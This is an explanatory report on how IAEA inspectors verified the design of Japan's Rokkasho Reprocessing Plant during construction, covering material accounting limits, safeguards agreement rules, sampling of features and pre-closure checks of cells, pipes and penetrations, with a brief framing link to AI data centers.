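# Design information verification during construction of Japan's Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, and its application to AI data centers

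## The Rokkasho plant and why its design had to be verified

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, in Aomori Prefecture in northern Japan, is a facility for chemically separating plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), began building it in 1993 and has still not finished. Separated plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs, and Japan has committed by treaty to use its plutonium only for peaceful purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks such commitments, therefore has to be able to tell whether any plutonium goes missing. The measures it uses to do this are called safeguards.

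Much of the important equipment at Rokkasho is in rooms that nobody can enter once spent fuel has passed through them. IAEA inspectors therefore compared pipes, tanks and wall openings with the declared design during construction, and tried to preserve their findings for the decades when they could not look again. An agreement to limit AI computing would raise a related problem for data centers, where inspectors could see power feeds and network links most easily during construction.

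### From spent fuel to powder

Spent fuel reaches the plant as bundles of metal tubes packed with uranium oxide. About 1% of the heavy metal has turned into plutonium. Another few percent is fission products, the fragments of split atoms, which make the fuel intensely radioactive. Reprocessing separates the plutonium and uranium from the fission products. Sato (1989) described the steps in *The Status of Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* on behalf of the company then planning the plant.

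Machines first shear the fuel into short pieces. Nitric acid dissolves the contents and leaves empty pieces of tubing, called hulls, and centrifuges then remove fine solid particles from the solution. In the separation stage, the solution meets an organic solvent inside tall columns, where pulses keep the two liquids mixing. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, while the fission products stay in the acid. This chemistry is called Purex. More columns purify the plutonium, and banks of mixing and settling tanks purify the uranium. In conversion, the last stage, the operator blends the plutonium solution with some of the uranium solution, evaporates the liquid with microwaves and heats the residue until it becomes a mixed oxide powder. The rest of the uranium becomes a separate powder. The leftover acid, which contains nearly all the radioactivity, goes to a furnace that binds it into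 glass.

The plutonium is in solution from the dissolver until it is converted to powder. An inspector can't track a solution by counting items and reading serial numbers, as with fuel bundles, and it can flow through any connected pipe.

Because of the radiation, process equipment sits in cells, thick-walled rooms that are closed to people once the plant operates. A penetration is an opening through a cell's wall, floor or ceiling for a pipe, cable, duct or instrument. JNFL closed cells permanently at the end of construction, and inspectors rechecked a random selection of the contents just beforehand (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*). *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), an earlier and longer version of that account, says inspectors could in theory retrace some of the critical pipe runs later, "although with great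 difficulty". For the rest, inspectors have to rely on what somebody saw and recorded before the cell closed.

### The terms of design verification

Design information is what a state tells the IAEA about a facility's purpose, layout, equipment, material flows and accounting procedures. States are legally required to supply it, and they do so in a design information questionnaire (DIQ), which they update when the facility changes. In design information examination (DIE), which is desk work, IAEA staff study the declared documents and use them to plan the facility's inspections. Inspectors carry out design information verification (DIV) on site, checking that the facility matches the declaration and continues to match it.

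The second half of that definition is the hard part at a reprocessing plant. An inspector who traces a pipe learns only where it runs that day. To rely on the finding ten years later, the IAEA needs continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that something verified earlier has not changed since. An intact seal on a hatch or camera footage without gaps can provide this evidence. From experience at an older Japanese plant, Ehinger and Johnson concluded that every initial check needs either a way to maintain continuity of knowledge or some provision for repeating the check throughout the plant's life.

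Inspectors look mainly for diversion routes, the paths by which nuclear material could leave the declared process without anyone measuring or seeing it. Even an ordinary maintenance drain would be a diversion route if it connected a plutonium line to a vessel outside the declared flow.

### Why accounting alone was not enough

The IAEA's basic tool is bookkeeping. Inspectors take the plutonium in the plant at the start of a period, add the measured inputs, and subtract the measured outputs and the plutonium there at the end. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". It would be zero if the instruments were perfect and the operator honest. Because instruments have errors, the remainder can be above or below zero even when nobody has taken anything, and inspectors must decide how large a remainder should worry them.

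The plant's scale makes that decision much harder. Rokkasho can reprocess up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant completion delayed again*. The Japan Times' *New delay to Japan's atomic fuel processing plant puts it 19 years* (2014) gives its design output as up to 8 tonnes of separated plutonium a year. The IAEA's Safeguards Glossary puts the expected uncertainty of a plutonium balance at a reprocessing plant at 1% (one standard deviation), or 80 kg on a year's output of 8 tonnes. That is ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, the approximate amount from which a nuclear explosive could be made.

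The problem was less severe at earlier plants under inspection. Ehinger and Johnson give figures for the small German plant at Karlsruhe (WAK) and for Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai. They do not state Tokai's plutonium output, so the table gives an estimate based on the assumption that its fuel was about 1% plutonium, like that of the other two plants.

| Plant | Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | 1% of the plutonium | In significant quantities |
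|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 3 kg | 0.4 |
| Tokai | 100 tonnes | about 1,000 kg | 10 kg | 1.3 |
| Rokkasho | 800 tonnes | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 10 |

The 8 tonnes is a maximum. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, cited a lower projection of about 6.6 tonnes a year at full capacity in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). At that rate, the error would be about 66 kg, or eight significant quantities, which hardly changes the argument.

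The annual balance can reliably detect only large losses. Suppose the IAEA will tolerate one false alarm in twenty years of honest operation. With a standard deviation of 80 kg and normally distributed errors, it has to set the alarm threshold at about 132 kg. Removing 8 kg over the year then raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. For the IAEA to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, the loss would have to be about 263 kg, or roughly 33 significant quantities.

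Balancing the books more often helps, up to a point. Inspectors call this near-real-time accountancy. Tokai, where specialists had studied it since 1978, began using it in 1991, with a balance each month. In an average month at full capacity, Rokkasho would process about 670 kg of plutonium, and 1% of that is just under 7 kg. A thief who took 8 kg in a single month would trigger the same kind of alarm about one time in three, and in practice less often, since this estimate leaves out errors in measuring the tanks' contents at the end of each month. A thief who spread the 8 kg over the year would take under 700 grams a month and again be nearly undetectable. Adding up the months averages out random errors but doesn't reduce systematic ones, such as those from a tank gauge that always reads slightly high. Ehinger and Johnson identify the lack of reliable figures for the operator's measurement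 errors as a major problem with the method at Tokai.

Some of the plutonium is also hard to measure because it clings to hulls or remains in pipes, pumps and evaporators when the operator closes the accounts. At Karlsruhe, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering samples before analysis. The measurements therefore missed particles of undissolved fuel, which continued through the process and ended up in the high-level waste. Ehinger and Johnson think the quantities were certainly very small, but nobody could say how small. The episode shows how a routine laboratory practice can unintentionally bias the accounts.

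The errors described above arise in measuring plutonium that passes a measuring point. Better instruments would not help with plutonium that never reaches one. The first accurate measurement in a reprocessing plant is of dissolved fuel in the input accountability tank. If a pipe branched off upstream of that tank, solution leaving through it would never be recorded as an input, so the material balance would close without showing a loss. The only remaining check would be to compare the measured input with the plutonium content that the reactor operator had calculated for the fuel. But Ehinger and Johnson list poor reactor calculations among the causes of routine differences between the two figures, so a modest shortfall might not stand out.

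This is why inspectors supplement the accounts with assurance about the plant's layout and operation. Plutonium solution can leave a concrete cell only through a pipe, a sample line, a waste drum or some other physical route. If inspectors know all the routes, they can put an instrument, a camera or a seal on the ones that matter, and the resulting evidence does not grow weaker as throughput rises. They can also track solution levels from tank to tank to check whether the plant is running as declared. These measures make the 80 kg measurement error harder to exploit, though no smaller, because anyone hiding a theft within it would still have to take the material out by a route that inspectors know and watch. This protection depends on how well inspectors know the routes, which is why it was so important for them to see the cells before they were closed.

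### Tokai, and the planning of Rokkasho

The IAEA had already seen at Tokai the problems caused by involving inspectors late. When that plant began operating in 1978, operators owed the IAEA a design declaration only six months before start-up, long after the concrete had set. An improvement plan that the IAEA launched there in 1987 originally covered 28 needs and ran for about ten years. It showed that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough, had had "little to no input" in its early design, and had to strengthen or replace early retrofits that were unusable or inadequate. An unattended sampling system would have been too intrusive and too expensive to add, and Ehinger and Johnson describe laying data lines in a finished plant as nearly impossible. Their two reports, written for two American national laboratories, overlap heavily and so count as one source, though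 a detailed one. Their main lesson from Tokai is that safeguards should be developed along with the plant instead of being added at the end of construction.

The timing was better at Rokkasho. Basic design began in February 1987, according to Sato, and the IAEA started to address the planned plant the same year. Some people outside Japan openly doubted whether the agency could handle a plant eight times the size of Tokai. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 specialists worked through the difficulties in a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), with much of the funding coming from the Japanese government. LASCAR recommended, among other things, submitting design information early so that the parties had time to discuss inspectors' equipment and staffing. Johnson and Ehinger judge that LASCAR had some influence on the plant and much more on the safeguards approach. They also judge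 that some of its measures proved more expensive and technically harder than its members had expected.

In 1991 the IAEA set up a project office for the plant within its safeguards department. The office had five heads between then and 2006, and by the final stage the project team had about 35 members. Ehinger and Johnson list staff turnover as a difficulty of any long project with the IAEA. It directly affects design verification because the person who needs a finding may never have met the person who made it.

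### Construction, delays and status in late 2026

Sato's schedule had construction starting in 1991 and commercial operation in 1997. Construction began two years late, and the delay has grown since. JNFL ran tests with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008 and had trouble turning liquid waste into glass, according to the timeline in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rokkasho redux* (2024). The Fukushima accident followed in 2011. In December 2013, new Japanese safety standards for fuel cycle facilities came into force, with requirements on earthquakes, fires, flooding and severe accidents that the plant as built did not meet. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority approved JNFL's revised safety measures in July 2020, and review of the detailed design has continued since.

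In August 2024 JNFL announced a delay of about two and a half years, to fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. It was the 27th delay since construction began. One large cause was an unfinished review of the ground model used for the earthquake-resistant design, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials explained in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

There is serious doubt that JNFL can meet that date. Aomori's governor said it "will definitely be delayed", while the national government held to the deadline (Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026)). In June the utility Kansai Electric told Fukui Prefecture that JNFL had finished explaining its design rules to the regulator, needed three to four months to prepare an amended application, and had not changed its target (Kansai Electric's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告*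 (2026)). On 7 September the regulator's review team was still telling JNFL to continue preparing that application and to explain further how it would conduct its pre-use inspections (Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026)). To meet the deadline, JNFL would have to obtain approval and complete the remaining inspections and a good deal of building work within seven months.

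JNFL will call the plant complete when it receives the regulator's pre-use confirmation, which does not mean that the plant will be reprocessing fuel. The company dates the start of operation from the first new shearing of spent fuel, a distinction quoted in the campaign group FoE Japan's *六ヶ所再処理工場のしゅん工前のガラス固化体製造（溶液・廃液処理）に関する質問書* (2026). In its provisional plan of January 2026, JNFL expects to recover 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, and to reprocess 400 tonnes of fuel, half the plant's annual capacity, in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026)). The site has enough spent fuel to reprocess, with 2,968 tonnes in storage in autumn 2025 (The Nation's *890 Tons of TEPCO N-Fuel kept at Aomori reprocessing plant* (2025)).

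The spent-fuel tests contaminated process areas, so inspectors lost the chance to walk through them and look at the pipework about twenty years before the plant's likely opening. JNFL is still altering the plant. Its progress report for July 2026 lists protective works against tornadoes, fire, flooding and severe accidents, and shows further work to connect new equipment to old (Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況（2026年7月28日時点）* (2026)). Where this work affects equipment that the IAEA has already verified, the agency needs a declaration of the change and some way of confirming that nothing else has changed.

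## Declaring the design and deciding what to check

An inspector can tell whether a pipe belongs in a cell only by comparing it with a declared design. The IAEA therefore needs a plant's drawings before it can verify anything, and it needs them while the cells are still open. It also has to decide which features on those drawings are worth checking.

### The legal duty

States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency negotiates these agreements from its template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153. Paragraphs 42 to 48 of the template cover design information.

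Under paragraph 42, a state must describe a new facility "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". The actual deadline is set in a separate document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which the state and the IAEA can change by agreement without amending the main text. Paragraph 45 requires the state to give notice of any modification that matters for safeguards, far enough ahead for the IAEA to adjust its procedures. Paragraph 48 lets the IAEA send inspectors to verify, in co-operation with the state, what the state has declared.

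Paragraph 46 lists what the IAEA may do with the design information. The agency uses it to divide the plant into accounting areas, choose the points where it will measure material, and decide where to put seals and cameras. These choices have a lasting effect because paragraph 76 limits routine inspections to the "strategic points" named in the Subsidiary Arrangements. Inspectors can visit other parts of the plant to verify its design, but if the desk study misses a diversion route, routine inspections may never cover it.

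Japan signed its own agreement in March 1977, and it entered into force that December. The design articles in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977* (1978) keep the template's numbering and most of its wording. The main difference is in an attached protocol, under which the Japanese government and the IAEA examine the design information jointly. The government gathers the information using an agreed questionnaire and sends it with its own proposals for inspection methods and an estimate of the effort that routine inspections will need. The IAEA remains responsible for verification on site, again in co-operation with the government. The protocol's stated aim is to avoid duplicating the work of Japan's own inspectors. It also means that the state under inspection helps to decide which features of its plant matter, and therefore knows which ones were chosen.

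### When the declaration is due

Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements sets the deadline. The 1976 version normally required a state to report a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2009). Under this six-month rule, inspectors at Tokai had only a finished plant to examine. A reprocessing plant can take ten years to build, so if a state waited until the deadline, inspectors would see only about the last 5% of construction.

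In 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors changed the policy, calling on states to provide preliminary design information as soon as they decide to build a facility, to authorize its construction or to modify it (quoted in Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009, *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*). States then provide more detail as the design develops, through construction and commissioning. The new deadline is known as modified Code 3.1. States usually accept it by exchanging letters with the IAEA to change their Subsidiary Arrangements.

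Iran's dispute over the rule shows what inspectors lose without it. Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It later suspended the modified code. The IAEA asked it to reconsider in March 2007 and reported no progress more than a year later (IAEA 2008). In September 2009 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Fordow near the city of Qom. Iran sent a preliminary DIQ on 18 October, and inspectors made their first design verification visit on 26 and 27 October (IAEA 2009).

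Iran said it decided to build Fordow in the second half of 2007. The modified code required Iran to give the IAEA preliminary information then, about two years before inspectors first saw the site. In those two years, inspectors could have watched the work and asked about each space as it was built. Under the 1976 text, Iran could have waited to provide the information until 180 days before the first uranium arrived.

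*More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, a New Paradigms Forum commentary, argues that Iran could not lawfully return to the old text on its own because Subsidiary Arrangements change only by agreement. The template's wording supports this reading, and the IAEA found Iran's silence inconsistent with its obligations. In 2010 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to comply with its safeguards agreement, including modified Code 3.1 (IAEA, 2011). But in February 2024 the IAEA reported that Iran had broken ground for a reactor without the required notice, according to *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), a brief from FDD, an advocacy think tank that had seen the agency's report.

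The 1992 rule cannot force a state to declare a plant, but it makes an undeclared building site itself evidence of a breach. Under the 180-day rule, a state whose site is found can reply that it would have declared the plant in time, and nobody can prove otherwise.

The problem at Rokkasho was different because Japan was willing to declare the design early. The LASCAR forum had recommended that states submit design information early, and that states and inspectors keep declaring and verifying the design throughout a plant's life. The IAEA received Rokkasho's preliminary design features very early, which gave inspectors time to plan their checks. Ehinger and Johnson say this also allowed early site visits and let the agency plan its staffing. Early notice should also have let the IAEA ask for design changes, but the agency had little influence over the design because JNFL's contracts made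 changes very difficult and the IAEA, which had not settled its safeguards approach, could not yet say what it needed.

Durst and colleagues say JNFL and the IAEA began talking in the late 1980s, but inspectors did not start reviewing the initial design drawings until the mid-1990s. They date the ground-breaking to 1996, though the date usually given for the start of construction is 1993. If the earlier date is right, the builders may have started before the inspectors had studied the drawings.

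### What the questionnaire contains

The plant's operator fills in the DIQ and the national authorities pass it to the IAEA. The form covers four subjects, which follow paragraph 43 of the template:

- the facility's identity, purpose, capacity and location;
- its layout, with the form, location and flow of nuclear material and the position of important equipment;
- the features that bear on accounting, containment and surveillance;
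- the procedures for measuring, recording and taking stock of the material.

An IAEA official responsible for the facility checks the answers for completeness and consistency and compares them with other available information, including photographs and magazine articles. Questions go back to the operator through the national authorities.

For a reprocessing plant, general answers under these headings aren't enough. From their experience at Tokai, Ehinger and Johnson list what else inspectors need: accurate drawings of the cells, equipment and flow routes around every important measuring point, and the operator's procedures for mixing, sampling and transferring solutions. The list also includes the measurement error for each instrument and method, the expected amount of liquid waste, and details of the chemical supply and utility systems that bear on safeguards. Operators often treat process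 information as proprietary, and Ehinger and Johnson say it remains hard to obtain.

The quality of the answers also varies. The United States had given the IAEA a set of model answers to help states complete the form, but by 2009 these were about thirty years old. Durst and colleagues estimated that updating them for ten types of facility would cost $100,000 in total, which is little compared with the cost of inspecting a plant against a poor declaration.

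*Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists seven things that the IAEA has to verify. This Idaho National Laboratory report covers the same workshop as the one by Durst and colleagues, so the two documents are effectively one source. Many of the workshop's participants had been IAEA inspectors or had helped with design verification. The table condenses the report's list.

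| What the inspector confirms | Reason |
|---|---|
| Name and location | To establish that this is the declared facility |
| External size and manner of construction | To judge the facility's overall capacity |
| Size of the main process areas, and absence of undeclared process space | To estimate process capacity and look for concealed or connected areas |
| Size, number and arrangement of essential equipment, vessels and piping | To confirm capacity and choose measuring points |
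| Flow paths of nuclear material, with entries, exits and means of transfer | To confirm the declared path and find possible diversion routes |
| Storage areas, places where material accumulates, and containment and surveillance features | To decide how to measure and watch the stock |
| Installed or planned safeguards instruments | To judge whether their data will be accurate, complete and secure enough for accounting |

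In most of these checks, the inspector looks in the building for something shown on a drawing. Confirming that there is no undeclared space is harder because no drawing shows where to look. Inspectors have to account for the building's whole volume, including basements and pipe trenches, and ask what lies behind any wall that the plans do not explain.

The official responsible for the facility turns the results of the desk study into a design information verification plan, which sets out the checks for each phase of the plant's life, from before construction to decommissioning. The IAEA's manual has separate activity codes for material flow, utility systems and penetrations, among others. The desk study also produces an essential equipment list, which names the items that affect what the plant can do and how much material it can hold. Inspectors later use this list as a baseline for finding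 changes.

### Finding diversion routes in the drawings

A hypothetical cell has three tanks. Plutonium solution enters tank A and, on the declared route, flows to tank B, where a gauge measures it before it moves on. A drain pipe also runs from the bottom of A, through a valve that the operator normally keeps closed, to tank C, which collects leaks and washings. Another pipe runs from C through a penetration in the cell wall to the waste treatment area.

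In normal operation all the plutonium goes from A to B, and a simple flow diagram might show only that path. To find diversion routes, the inspector ignores the intended valve positions and treats the drawings as a map of every physical connection. Starting at A, the inspector follows each pipe through every vessel and valve until the path reaches a measuring point or the cell wall. The path to B ends at a gauge, but the path through the drain valve and tank C reaches the wall without passing one, so it is a diversion route.

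Pipes that bring things into the tank need the same attention. If an acid supply line enters A from above and its end dips below the surface of the solution, someone outside the cell might be able to siphon solution back through it. They could not do this if the line ended well above the highest liquid level. A diagram of connections would look the same in both cases, so the inspector needs the fabrication drawing of the tank. The possibility of siphoning is one reason to ask for information about chemical supply systems that never carry plutonium when the plant runs as declared.

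Once the route is known, the IAEA can put a seal on the drain valve, a level gauge in tank C or a radiation detector where the pipe leaves the cell. Each choice depends on facts about the building. A seal on the valve is useless if a second pipe bypasses it, and a gauge in tank C may miss material if the tank is connected to something the drawing does not show. The inspector therefore adds those facts to the list of things to verify before the cell closes.

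How much a route matters depends on what flows through it. Suppose, again with invented round numbers, that the solution contains 2 grams of plutonium per litre near the start of the process and 200 grams per litre after purification. A significant quantity, 8 kg, would be contained in 4,000 litres at the start but only 40 litres at the end. A narrow drain that would take days to remove that much plutonium from a tank at the start could remove it from a tank at the end in under an hour.

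Inspectors began this kind of search during the first review of Rokkasho's drawings. Durst and colleagues say that the review mainly checked whether the drawings were consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity, but that inspectors also looked for possible removal pathways and places to put surveillance devices, especially in the spent fuel pond and the section where machines shear and dissolve the fuel. Many IAEA inspectors had not been trained to read the several kinds of engineering drawing this work involves, and an inspector who can't read a piping diagram well may overlook a removal route shown on it.

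However carefully inspectors read the drawings, they can find only the connections that the state has declared. A state that planned to remove plutonium through a hidden pipe would leave the pipe off the drawings or install it later. Inspectors can use the drawings to work out where a hidden connection would be most useful, but they have to check on site whether one exists.

### Ranking the features and sampling the rest

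Under paragraph 6 of the template agreement, the IAEA is to use random sampling and concentrate on the stages where material could readily be turned into weapons. Ehinger and Johnson report that verifying every relevant design feature at Rokkasho was impossible, so the IAEA set priorities according to each feature's importance for safeguards. Inspectors checked every feature in some groups and only a small random sample in others. They used the same reasoning to decide how closely to follow the calibration of each tank.

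Ehinger and Johnson do not say which features went into which group, or what the lowest percentage was. The analysis of diversion routes suggests some sensible grounds for the ranking. A pipe deserves a full check if it could carry concentrated plutonium past a measuring point and will be out of reach after start-up. A cable duct between two rooms that never contain plutonium can go into a group that inspectors only sample. Features in between are harder to place, particularly where a later measurement might reveal misuse but is not certain to.

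An invented example shows how much protection sampling gives. Suppose that one of the lower-priority groups contains 400 penetrations, and that inspectors choose 100 of them at random. If the builder has altered exactly one, the chance that it is among the 100 is 100/400, or 25%. If the builder has altered four, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is

(300/400) × (299/399) × (298/398) × (297/397) ≈ 0.315,

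so they find at least one with a probability of about 68.5%. Raising the chance to 95% would take 211 inspections if there were four altered penetrations, and 380 if there were only one.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and some of them are generous:

- Inspectors choose at random, and the builder can't predict the choice. If the builder knows which 100 they will inspect, the chance of finding an alteration elsewhere is zero. At Rokkasho the government took part in examining the design, so it could have known how the IAEA ranked each feature. The particular items to be sampled would have had to stay secret until inspectors arrived.
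- An inspector always recognizes an altered penetration. If inspectors recognized only 80% of the alterations they looked at, the two probabilities would fall to 20% and about 59%.
- Nothing changes after the inspection. A builder who waits until the inspectors have left and then drills a new hole faces no risk from this sample at all.
- The list of 400 is complete. Inspectors draw the sample from the declared design, so an undeclared penetration has no chance of selection. They can find it only by looking over the whole wall and comparing every opening with the drawing.

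The case of a single alteration matters most. Someone who steals from sealed cans may have to tamper with many of them to collect 8 kg, and each one adds to the risk of detection. A single hidden pipe can carry any amount, given time, so a careful builder would alter only one penetration and face only the 25% risk of detection. That might be enough to deter a government with a lot to lose, but it is weak assurance about any feature that could provide a complete diversion route. This is a good reason to check the most important group in full.

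Sampling works much better as a test of the declaration as a whole. If 20 of the 400 penetrations differed from the drawings because of careless record-keeping, a sample of 100 would include at least one more than 99% of the time. Inspectors who found several such errors would have reason to distrust the remaining drawings and widen their checks.

### Sensitive drawings

Inspectors want the detailed drawings that operators and governments most want to protect. The drawings may contain a supplier's commercial secrets, and the design of a reprocessing plant could help another country separate plutonium for weapons. The template therefore limits the IAEA to the minimum information necessary. Paragraph 8 also lets a state ask the IAEA to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's own premises, provided the information remains available there for further examination. Article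 8(c) of Japan's agreement contains the same provision.

At Rokkasho, inspectors first studied the drawings at JNFL's office in Tokyo. JNFL kept them on a secured computer inside a protective enclosure, with seals from both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities. Later, at the construction site, JNFL's drawings were kept in locked cabinets in the inspectors' office, again under joint seal. Ehinger and Johnson recommend this arrangement for any sensitive information the state has to provide, and advise the parties to keep the amount of such information small.

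The state's seal is there so that IAEA staff can't open the cabinet alone and copy its contents without the government knowing. The IAEA's seal assures inspectors that nobody has replaced a drawing. Without that assurance, an operator could move a pipe, substitute a drawing that shows its new position and pass every later comparison.

Johnson and Ehinger say that when a feature is too sensitive to show directly, inspectors can often verify it indirectly, by observing tests or checking the equipment around it. For example, if an operator will not reveal the inside of a separation unit, inspectors could trace every pipe that enters or leaves it and measure what goes in and comes out during a trial run. This would show that the unit performed its declared function that day, but not whether it could also run in some other way, which inspectors sometimes need to know.

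Secrecy also makes the permitted checks slower and less reliable. Bean and colleagues found that reference materials were often locked away from the place under inspection, and they counted access to those materials among inspectors' greatest needs. An inspector in a crowded cell has to check a pipe against memory or notes, then return to the office to settle any doubt. By then the builders may have covered the pipe. Specialists in Vienna cannot open the file when a question comes up, and a new member of the team has to travel to Japan to study the most sensitive parts of the design.

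The minimum-information rule also creates a problem, because inspectors cannot judge whether a drawing is irrelevant until they have seen it. If an operator withholds the plan of a utility system, saying that the system never carries plutonium, the IAEA must either accept the claim or press for a document it may not need. The siphoning example above depends on this kind of drawing.

Durst and colleagues suggested that inspectors could carry the design information in a protected file on a laptop or tablet. They could then compare a pipe with its drawing on the spot, but the state would have to let its most sensitive drawings leave the sealed cabinet each time an inspector entered a cell.

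## Inspecting cells, pipes and penetrations before closure

Inspectors can check a feature only until later construction blocks access to it. Concrete covers trenches, tanks block the view of walls, and insulation covers pipes. Inspectors therefore have to time their visits to the construction schedule. At Rokkasho, they at first visited about once every three months. When contractors began installing pipes and vessels in the process areas, the visits became monthly, according to Durst and colleagues.

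The imaginary three-tank cell from the previous section illustrates what such visits involve. Its declared route runs from tank A to tank B, and a drain leads from A through tank C and out through the wall. The table shows the stages of this cell's construction in their usual order.

| Stage | What inspectors can see | What the next stage covers | Drawings for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excavation | Depth and outline of the hole, trenches, buried pipes | The ground under and beside the building | Site plan, foundation drawings |
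| Bare concrete cell | Room dimensions, every opening in the walls and floor | Lower walls and floor | Architectural and structural drawings, list of penetrations |
| Tanks in place | Position and size of tanks, their pipe connections | Connections underneath and behind | Equipment layout, tank fabrication drawings |
| Pipes and ducts in place | Each run from end to end | Runs behind other pipes or under insulation | Piping, instrument and ventilation drawings |
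| Finished cell | The whole interior, for the last time | Everything | The latest version of all of these |

The published accounts of Rokkasho describe excavation checks, pipe tracing and the recheck before closure. The other details below come from general IAEA practice and ordinary building work.

### The excavation and the bare cell

Many of Rokkasho's process buildings have up to four basement levels. Durst and colleagues say that inspectors checked how deep the excavations were before contractors poured the basements, to rule out undeclared space. Depth is easy to measure in an open hole but very hard to measure afterwards. Suppose the drawings show four levels that need 27 metres, including the foundation slab. A hole 33 metres deep would leave room for a fifth level, but someone who measured only the inside of the finished building would find just the four declared levels.

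Inspectors can use the same reasoning above ground. They normally measure a building's exterior and then its rooms, and look closely at corridors, doorways, pipe trenches and upper decks that could extend the process area beyond its declared limits. For example, a building might measure 40 metres across on the outside, while the three 10-metre rooms inspectors measure inside and the four 1.5-metre walls shown in the drawings add up to only 36 metres. The missing 4 metres could be extra shielding or an undeclared corridor. Very thick concrete is normal in a reprocessing plant, so the gap would not look odd to a visitor, but inspectors who saw the walls going up would know what was inside them.

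The penetrations are also easiest to see while the cell is bare, before tanks and pipes block the view. An inspector can record the position and diameter of each opening and compare them with the structural drawings. Matching the openings on the two sides of a wall is harder, because designers often put a bend or a step in a penetration to stop radiation from travelling straight out of the cell, and this also prevents an inspector from seeing through it. Feeding a cable through would show which openings connect. Spare penetrations, which builders cap and leave for future needs, are worth recording even when they match the drawings, because someone could later run a pipe through them without drilling.

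Ehinger and Johnson's lessons from the Tokai plant include the need to verify and document any penetration that someone could use to "transfer or control" nuclear material. This includes openings for cables, because someone outside the cell could use a wire to open the drain valve under tank A.

### Tanks, pipes and sampling lines

Once the tanks are in place, inspectors can check their positions and outside dimensions and count their nozzles, the short stubs where pipes join. Suppose the fabrication drawing of tank A shows nine: an inlet, an outlet, a drain, an acid supply, a vent, a sampling line, two instrument tubes and a capped spare. A tenth nozzle would be a discrepancy even with no pipe connected. Counting the nozzles also gives inspectors a complete list of pipes to trace. Some nozzles may be underneath the tank or close to a wall, so inspectors can see them properly only before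 the crane sets the tank down.

A tank's outside dimensions give a rough idea of its capacity, but they can mislead when the tank is ring-shaped, because the volume also depends on the size of the hollow center. Designers often choose this shape for concentrated plutonium solution because a thin layer of liquid is less likely to sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors get a much better figure later, when the operator calibrates the tank with measured amounts of liquid.

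At Rokkasho, inspectors traced and documented the critical pipe runs. Ehinger and Johnson do not give the number of runs or the procedure. Such details are most likely to appear in *Innovative Approaches to DIE/DIV Activities at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a conference paper by Creusot, Chesnay, Johnson and others from 2004, when the work was still going on. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues cite it in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*.

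Tracing a pipe means following it by eye and hand from one end to the other and noting every branch, valve and wall on the way. In the example, the inspector starts under tank A, finds the drain valve and continues to tank C, then follows the second pipe to the wall and picks it up again on the other side. Tracing is difficult where several identical steel pipes run side by side behind a tank, because two of them could swap positions there without anyone noticing. The labels are not proof of which pipe is which, because the operator put them there.

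A water test can help. If 1,000 litres leave tank A and 1,000 litres arrive in tank B, no open branch has diverted a noticeable amount. But the test can't replace the trace, because it would not detect a branch behind a closed valve.

Sampling lines are easy to overlook because they are narrow. Each carries a little solution from a tank to a bench outside the cell, where a machine fills small vials for analysis. If the line labelled "A" actually starts in tank C, the laboratory will analyze the wrong solution, even if its measurements are accurate. For this reason, Ehinger and Johnson conclude from experience at Tokai that inspectors must be able to verify the source of any sample taken remotely. Someone could also use a sampling line to remove solution from the cell. At a tenth of a litre per minute, it would take less than seven hours to remove the 40 litres of purified solution that made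 up a significant quantity in the earlier example.

Ventilation ducts need less exact measurement, but inspectors should compare their routes and diameters with the drawings. They should also look inside the ducts where they can, because a large duct has room for a small pipe.

### The last check before closure

The results of a trace become less certain once workers go back into the cell. Johnson and Ehinger say the biggest challenge at Rokkasho was maintaining continuity of knowledge and making sure nobody changed anything afterwards. This is why inspectors rechecked a random selection of cell interiors just before permanent closure. A builder who waited until after the trace to add a pipe could still have been caught, but only if inspectors chose that cell.

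In their earlier account, Ehinger and Johnson concede that efforts to maintain continuity were made "not always successfully". They do not say which cells had gaps, what share of all cells inspectors rechecked, or whether inspectors rechecked the cells with gaps. Without those facts, an outsider can't judge how good the evidence is for any particular cell.

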